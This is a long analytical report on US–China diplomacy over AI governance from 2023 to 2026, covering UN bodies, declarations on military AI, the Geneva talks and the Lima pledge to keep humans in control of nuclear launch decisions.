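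Any American consent lasted about a month. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration objected to "burdensome regulations" and to growing Chinese Communist Party influence over international efforts. It preferred to set the world's standards by exporting American technology.

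When the panel's members came up for appointment in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China voted in favour, and its delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. That request is about development and has little to do with the catastrophic harm mentioned in the Bletchley text.

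The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He also said that countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", which states a principle but also promotes Chinese products. Liubai (2026), in *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国*, retold a Christian Science Monitor report on that week's AI meetings for a Chinese news site. According to that account, the United States sent one official of assistant-secretary level from its Commerce Department, though someone from the White House spoke the next day. Linda Bonyo, who founded a Kenyan legal organisation, said that she used to hold online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could join, but now holds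 them in the morning to suit Chinese participants.

The Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, when the next co-chairs are expected to seek "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security, while Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Kratsios also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's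 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington began the same day, and by its end the two governments had agreed to set up their incident channel. A prediction of the visit's outcome based on Kratsios's speech would have been wrong, because the administration objected to global bodies but was quite willing to deal with Beijing directly.

### Military AI

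The United States and China endorsed a common text on military AI nine months before the Bletchley summit. It was the "Call to Action" from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague in February 2023. About 50 other countries also endorsed it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* says instead that China stayed out of the first two REAIM texts. The RSIS account is more reliable because it treats the two summits separately, while Dawn's report treats them as if they had produced one document.

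The US State Department used the same occasion to launch its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Its endorsers say they will test military AI properly, keep senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have joined, but China has not. It had just endorsed similar principles in The Hague, so American authorship may have deterred it more than the content did.

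First China and then the United States stopped endorsing the documents issued at the REAIM summits. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither endorsed the "Pathways to Action", and only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it that day. The official list of endorsing countries, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45.

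The 20 principles that the two countries declined in A Coruña were mild. They included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to the same tension and to worsening US–China relations. It also notes a wider reluctance, since every nuclear-armed state either opposed a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

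### The signatures side by side

| Instrument | Date | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible military use of AI |
| US-led political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Author | Did not join | Testing, senior oversight, ability to switch systems off |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Warning of catastrophic harm; promise to cooperate on research |
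| General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Author | Co-sponsored | Safe civil AI for development |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | May 2024 | Endorsed | Not on the list | Shared understanding of AI's risks and benefits; safety science |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Endorsed | Not on the list | Thresholds for severe risk |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Author | Help for developing countries |
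| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Responsible military use of AI |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| General Assembly resolution on the panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Creates both bodies |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 20 principles on military AI |
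| General Assembly vote on the panel's members | February 2026 | Against | In favour | Appoints 40 experts |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Seven themes, voluntary initiatives |

### Did joint signatures show growing agreement?

Both countries backed six of these 13 texts: two of three in 2023, two of five in 2024, one of two in 2025 and one of three in 2026. These numbers are too small to prove a decline, but they don't show the rise that would be expected if the two countries were converging. The texts they both backed did not become more exact either. The strongest warning both have endorsed in such a text is still the one in the Bletchley Declaration. When ministers in Seoul tried to turn that warning into thresholds, China did not back their text.

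The pattern is better explained by two separate policies that sometimes overlap. The American position depends on who is president. Joe Biden's government backed all eight texts in the table up to the end of 2024. Of the five since then, Donald Trump's has endorsed one and allowed another to pass. China's position depends on the subject and the forum. It has supported every UN text and the texts from three of the four general AI summits, but no text on military AI since February 2023. The New Delhi text suited both policies without requiring either government to move towards the other.

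### Did the signatures cost nothing?

The New Delhi episode is the best evidence for this view, because Kratsios rejected global governance on the Friday and his government endorsed the declaration on the Saturday. The American co-sponsorship of China's 2024 resolution also supports it.

One or both governments did not endorse seven of the 13 texts, though both would presumably have endorsed them all if doing so had no consequences. The United States accepted a 117–2 defeat rather than let a panel of scientists be approved without a vote. Governments evidently think that a text can hurt them later, when other countries quote it back to them or build an institution on it. Although complying with these texts has required almost nothing, being associated with them has drawbacks that vary with the author, the forum and the audience at home. Refusing can also have few consequences, and some refusals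 in Paris and A Coruña may have been meant mainly for the hosts.

### What changed in either country

It is hard to find anything either government did because it had endorsed one of these texts. Biden signed his executive order on AI safety two days before the Bletchley Declaration. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the United States stayed on the declaration's list of signatories. China's rules for generative AI services also predated the declaration, taking effect in August 2023.

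The clearest apparent effect of the summits in China is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese research bodies presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the government safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, but none of the declarations required one.

The Bletchley summit did more to produce evidence than to change how the US or China behaved. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, it commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and spoke in that role at the Security Council's meeting in September 2026.

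The Bletchley summit may also have affected how the two governments dealt with each other. Two weeks after both countries endorsed its declaration, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to start official talks on AI. The summit had at least shown that each government could join the other in endorsing a warning about AI without political damage at home. But others had been working towards such talks since before Bletchley, so the two presidents might well have agreed to them anyway.

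## Official talks from 2023 to 2025

The United States had long pushed for the talks that Biden and Xi agreed to start in November 2023. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea "a cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls and felt that competition in AI was intensifying. In Gewirtz's account, they agreed once they realised that other countries wanted the two powers to show leadership and that China would give up little by discussing AI.

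### Predictions before the presidents met

The day before the two presidents met at Woodside, near San Francisco, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) predicted Track I or Track 1.5 talks, citing people familiar with the plan. One of them thought the talks might be a working group on "guardrails". In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, said he had also heard that a working group was possible. He added that Beijing wanted to use it to complain about technology controls.

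A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had gone further, reporting that the presidents were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Bishop wrote that he would be "shocked" by such a pledge. Mark MacCarthy of Brookings told Semafor that both militaries had used autonomous drones for some time and were unlikely to give them up, though he thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more plausible. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had heard that American diplomats felt "burned" by earlier attempts to discuss military AI because the Chinese had not seemed to engage seriously. Matt Murray of the State Department did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*.

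On 15 November Biden told reporters that the two countries would bring their experts together to discuss the risks and safety of AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covered AI in one sentence, which said the leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the same agreement but did not say what the talks were for. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Sheehan called the result "a modest deliverable" and noted that the main Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and listed AI next to subjects such as counternarcotics.

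Semafor was right about the channel. The South China Morning Post was wrong about the weapons pledge, although the presidents made a narrower statement on nuclear weapons a year later. Both newsrooms relied on unnamed sources and published within days of the meeting, so the results are better evidence of the quality of their sources than of their skill at forecasting. Bishop's prediction about technology controls could not be tested until the officials met.

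### Six months of preparation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, decided in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first meeting that spring. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that officials had discussed the meeting's agenda and goals several times since the summit. American officials told reporters not to expect concrete announcements. They described the meeting as an exchange of views on technical risks and a chance for each side to raise its concerns.

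China's foreign ministry gave a similar agenda but added global governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both governments also left room for matters of "respective" concern, a phrase broad enough to cover whatever mattered most to either side. US officials evidently knew this would include export controls. The South China Morning Post (2024) quoted one as saying that policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation".

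A second official told the newspaper that meeting was worthwhile however China responded. The United States was trying to persuade other countries to adopt its approach to AI safety, and the official said it would have more credibility with them if they saw it "engaging seriously" with China.

### The Geneva meeting

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials each from the United States and China talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. They were led by Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology.

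Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Sheehan had warned six months earlier that Chinese agencies were pushing different approaches to AI, and that China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which agency would represent the country abroad. The internet regulator had written most of China's AI rules and the science ministry had led the delegation to Bletchley, but the foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva.

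The American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of their talks. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account in full.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance, and using AI for economic and social development |
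| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Work with other countries | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Global rules and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk | Keep carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Bishop was therefore right that Beijing would use the channel to complain. The accounts agree on little except that the officials discussed AI's risks and that both governments wanted to stay in contact. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that, as expected, the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) still described the meeting of these mid-level officials as an important precedent.

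Observers generally expected the Geneva talks to lead to more meetings. The day before the talks, Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) described them as the first in a series. Afterwards, Geopolitechs said a second round was likely because the two governments had promised to stay in touch. No second round took place while Biden was president.

### What went wrong in Geneva

Three Americans later judged the meeting differently. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the United States had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China had brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass told Brookings in July 2026 that the meeting was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the talks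 could achieve. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who had overseen the policy, conceded that the meeting had no significant results, but he called it an important step and said that both sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work.

Singer and Hass both describe a mismatch but imply different remedies. If Hass is right, diplomats could have prevented it by agreeing on an agenda in advance. Singer thinks a useful conversation was impossible in 2024 because only one side took the most extreme risks seriously. If so, better preparation would only have exposed the problem sooner.

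The evidence favours Singer's explanation. Officials had spent months discussing the agenda, and Washington knew before the meeting that China would object to its export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended, who said the Chinese had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said in the same article that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He said they also found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI across its economy.

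Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the talks, doubted China's claim that it had little interest in the most advanced AI. He thought China had fallen behind because its laboratories lacked computing power. If he was right, Chinese officials may have understood the American warnings but still suspected that any limits would keep their country behind the United States.

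Sullivan's claim about areas of risk is harder to check, because neither government published a list. Nuclear weapons may have been one such area, since The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. MacCarthy and Schonander said the meeting focused on military uses of AI, though neither government mentioned military uses in its account. Sullivan also had an obvious reason to present the talks as a foundation for later work.

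The accounts also disagree about who attended. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva, which is hard to reconcile with Singer's description of the American team. Both governments named agencies and delegation leaders but not the other participants, so their statements don't resolve the disagreement. Singer's description of the Chinese team is incomplete, because four of the six Chinese bodies dealt mainly with domestic technology or economic policy.

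*MAD problem* (2026) goes further than Singer, reporting that Chinese officials would not discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its chip controls. But both governments said their officials had exchanged views on AI's risks. The Chinese officials probably described their general position and declined to go into detail.

Most of these recollections come from Americans, several of whom had worked for Biden. The day after the meeting, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation but American "hegemony" was undermining it.

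### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang met outside Beijing. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentioned "next steps" on AI safety but no second round. So only the Chinese government, which American officials blamed for the failure in Geneva, publicly promised another meeting.

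Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some form of cooperation but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a country that has better technology. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials suspicious of any deal that might keep their country in second place.

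Still, the lack of a second round under Biden is easy to explain. He left office eight months after the Geneva meeting, which had taken six months to arrange. Chinese officials may also have preferred to wait for the result of the US election. The presidents still discussed AI when they met in Lima in November 2024, where they reviewed their governments' work on AI risks and made their statement on nuclear weapons.

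After January 2025 the main obstacle to talks was in Washington. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz recalled that Vice President Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. He said talks on it were a "non-starter" because the United States did not want them. Both men served Biden and might be expected to criticise his successor, but the new administration's early decisions, such as its refusal to sign the Paris statement, support their accounts.

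Asia Society puts more weight on how the two governments organised the talks. It argues that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it. In its view, a channel run by institutions that had authority over advanced models and could test them would have been more likely to last. Later events partly support this view, since the State Department post that Center had held disappeared, while the government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the institute's survival led to no talks with China. A permanent staff might have made talks easier to restart, but it could hardly have held them against the White House's wishes.

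Chinese interest in AI safety was growing just as American interest fell. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that a Chinese government-backed framework on AI risks included little about misuse and loss of control in its 2024 version and more in its 2025 version. In September 2025, he asked people involved about the change, and they told him that safety was on the agenda but that they had not yet decided what they thought about it. Singer noted that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had also developed its own tests for extreme risks. If Washington had proposed a second meeting in late 2025, Chinese officials might have been better prepared to discuss the subjects they had brushed aside in Geneva, but this is only a guess, because Beijing still objected to export controls.

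The trade conflict of 2025 is a less convincing cause, because there were no AI talks that year for Beijing to suspend. The conflict did sour relations, and Sullivan described the controls that China announced that autumn on rare earths, metals needed to make chips, as "extreme". Beijing also has a habit of cutting off talks to show displeasure. It suspended military contacts in August 2022, and it ended climate talks the same year after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But trade negotiations may even have helped in the end, because the AI dialogue of 2026 grew out of them.

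### Expectations of Trump, and the meeting in Busan

Most of the evidence about what people expected from the new administration comes from later recollections. Sullivan's advice to Trump's team shows that he thought continued talks were worth trying, but not whether he expected them to happen. Amodei, however, voiced his scepticism about working with China at the time, in February 2025. He was right about official talks for the rest of that year, since none took place.

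When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they agreed to "work together" on AI, according to *MAD problem*. The phrase could equally refer to commerce or research, so it doesn't show that either president raised the dangers of AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* describes the summit as the start of a status quo that Beijing would consider broken if Washington tightened its chip controls again. As of early May 2026, the Geneva talks were still the only official AI dialogue the two countries had held, according to Geopolitechs.

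In the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to start such talks.

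## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches

Official talks stalled after the Geneva meeting, but Biden and Xi made one joint commitment related to AI. In Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were about to make a much broader pledge.

### The prediction of November 2023

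On 11 November 2023, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the two presidents were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The reporters relied on two unnamed sources and expected the announcement at the Woodside meeting four days later. Their prediction is easier to check than most because they named an event and a date.

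Bishop doubted that the presidents would make such a pledge. Sheehan told Semafor that a pledge would be significant, particularly on nuclear weapons, where American policy experts had pushed for years for a promise that only humans would control them.

The experts Breaking Defense interviewed before the meeting were more hopeful about nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, expected any agreement with China to be "low-hanging fruit" and thought nuclear command was an ideal candidate. He said nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons and "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House was interested in engaging China on the subject. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought the two sides "may not be there yet". Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford University argued that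 a promise not to automate nuclear command should be among the two countries' first agreements. But according to Asia Times, she doubted that Biden and Xi would agree to arms control talks on AI and nuclear weapons.

The word "ban" was a problem because it implied a binding restriction. Breaking Defense saw no sign that either country would accept one on its military use of AI, and noted that American law arguably prevents a president from committing to one without Congress.

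The autonomous weapons half of the prediction was also much less plausible than the nuclear half. Mark MacCarthy had pointed out that both armed forces already had autonomous drones. China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but defines them as systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off once running. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so Xi could have signed a ban on Chinese terms and given up almost nothing. A ban on American terms would have affected equipment that both countries were buying.

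The presidents made no such pledge at Woodside. The nuclear part of the prediction came true in a weaker form a year later, but the part about autonomous weapons had not come true by December 2026. The United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, and China abstained. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

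### Where the idea came from

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by the US Congress, proposed something close to the Lima statement. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

The same commission expected AI to take over much of the work that comes before such a decision. It said that information about a target normally passes from a sensor through a series of people to whatever will fire at it, and predicted that AI would automate some of the stages in between. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted this forecast in a July 2026 speech, which the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He took it to apply to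 both nuclear and conventional operations.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider joint commitment to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before the decision.

The US State Department included this language in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023 but later removed it. The declaration was voluntary and meant for dozens of countries, many of them US allies. On 13 November 2023, Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador for arms control, explained that many governments had welcomed the passage, but others thought the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and the department didn't want the passage to become a "stumbling block".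 Two days earlier, the South China Morning Post had predicted a nuclear pledge between the United States and China. Such a pledge was evidently harder to agree on than Wang suggested by calling it low-hanging fruit.

### The wording from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next morning, Chinese time. The formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), came first, and a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

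| Point | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The presidents "stressed the need" | The presidents "affirmed the need" |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudent and responsible development of military AI | Included | Absent | Included |
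| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |

The nuclear commitment is worded the same way in all three except for one verb, which may differ only because of translation. It therefore counts as a joint statement by the two leaders, unlike the commitment on military decisions that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026.

The other differences are harder to interpret. The formal Chinese readout left out AI risk and military AI, and the overview restored them in wording close to the American text. Perhaps the ministry had shortened the first text, or perhaps someone noticed that it no longer matched what the two sides had negotiated. Anyone who read only the formal readout would have thought Beijing had agreed to less than it had.

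None of the three texts mentions AI in the nuclear commitment itself; the connection comes from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, made the connection explicit by saying that humans "instead of AI" should control the decision.

### More than a year of negotiation

Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that this one sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. With the Chinese government, he wrote, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", though he admitted that the agreement might look easy because hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving nuclear weapons to AI.

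Sullivan attributed the delay partly to Chinese officials' inherent scepticism of American proposals to reduce risk. He also said that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would openly separate itself from Russia by agreeing to it with the United States. Sullivan knew only the American side of the negotiation, and a hard negotiation makes the result look more impressive, but China's behaviour elsewhere supports his account. A reporter in Lima reminded him that only weeks earlier China had refused to endorse the text from the military AI summit in Seoul, which also dealt with AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for China and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

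His dates may also help explain the 2023 prediction. Lima came a year and a day after Woodside, so a negotiation of more than a year must have begun by the Woodside meeting or very soon afterwards. The South China Morning Post's sources may have known about a real American proposal and mistaken it for a finished deal. Glaser's remark about White House interest, made that same week, fits this explanation. If so, the newspaper was partly right about the subject of the negotiation but badly misjudged how long it would take.

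### What the two presidents committed to

The commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one part of a much larger system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an RSIS paper by Mennesson and Harjani, says the system's functions include situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out orders. The Lima statement leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning, choosing targets and advising leaders.

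The pledge still allows AI systems to shape a launch decision. In a hypothetical case, an AI system that analyzes satellite data mistakes a rocket test for an attack, and a second system estimates the damage and ranks the possible responses. The president has a few minutes to decide, trusts the ranking and orders a strike. The government has kept its pledge because a human made the decision, even though nearly everything the president knew came from the two systems.

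Mennesson and Harjani describe several ways that using AI to inform nuclear decisions could go wrong. There is little real data for training or testing AI for nuclear crises, so a system that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. A machine's recommendation can also seem more objective than a person's, which makes officers under pressure more likely to follow it.

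The US armed forces already use AI in this wider area without breaking the Lima statement. In October 2024, a month before Lima, the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI provided "decision advantage" and improved deterrence. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball, who quoted both men, warned that greater speed could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

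Neither president defined human control. It could require a leader to consider the evidence independently, or only to approve what a machine recommends. The text agreed with China is narrower than the commitment the United States made with Britain and France, which also covers the actions that inform a decision.

Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping the pledge, because AI is harder to monitor than warheads and nuclear command systems are among the things governments guard most closely. The statement is unsigned and has no legal force. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry it out, Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

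### Whether it mattered

The simplest objection to the Lima statement is that it required no change from either country. Both leaders have selfish reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, so it had nothing to change, and there is no public evidence that China changed anything.

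This objection is strong but slightly overstated. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has some reason to automate retaliation, so that its weapons would launch even if nobody survived to give the order. That temptation could grow as weapons become faster. A promise to keep a human in the decision rules this out, at least on paper, and making the promise in public makes it somewhat harder to abandon.

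Sullivan defended the statement mainly as a first step, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that a basic principle was a good place to do so. He thought the longer-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. He called the statement nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which he defined as concerning how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

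This was the first time China had made the statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and it did so without Russia. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the White House readout largely repeated the previous year's and that the nuclear sentence was the one notable development. If the statement had required no concession, it is hard to see why China had turned down the Seoul text or why the State Department had needed to remove similar language from its own declaration. China may have objected to the forum or to American authorship more than to the principle, which would fit its record on other military AI texts. If so, private talks between two governments could produce an agreement that large summits could not.

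Little followed the Lima statement, which weakens the claim that it set a precedent. Sullivan said that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps", and there is little sign that the statement helped bring about the official talks that resumed in 2026. It does support the hopeful view that rivals can agree on precautions that require little sacrifice. But agreeing on one sentence took more than a year, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how long it would take to agree on a precaution that required real sacrifice.

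### Votes at the United Nations

Other governments quoted the Lima statement back to the United States and China. According to the United Nations, a UN committee approved a first resolution on military AI in general in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The United States voted in favour. A year later the committee considered a second text, on AI in nuclear command.

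In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of what China and the United States had affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also went well beyond the Lima statement, demanding human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, and to explain voluntarily how they put those policies into practice.

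The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
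|---|---|---|---|
| US–British–French commitment, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Made it | Not a party |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Made it | Made it |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Voted against | Abstained |

The United States had thus opposed a resolution that cited its own statement as an example, though it may still have supported the principle. RSIS reports that the American, British and French delegations objected because the text left out the benefits that AI could bring to nuclear command. China gave a similar explanation. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the matter until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text left out other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons, and differences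 in how countries run their command systems.

These explanations support a narrow reading of Lima. The Assembly asked the nuclear powers to extend human control from the final decision to the systems around it. They declined, and three of them said they saw advantages in using AI in those systems. RSIS goes further, concluding that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step and says that rivalry and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons limit its effect.

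The American position on military AI in general did change after Lima. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's worry that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The Trump administration had raised the same objection to the UN's work on civilian AI. China neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained.

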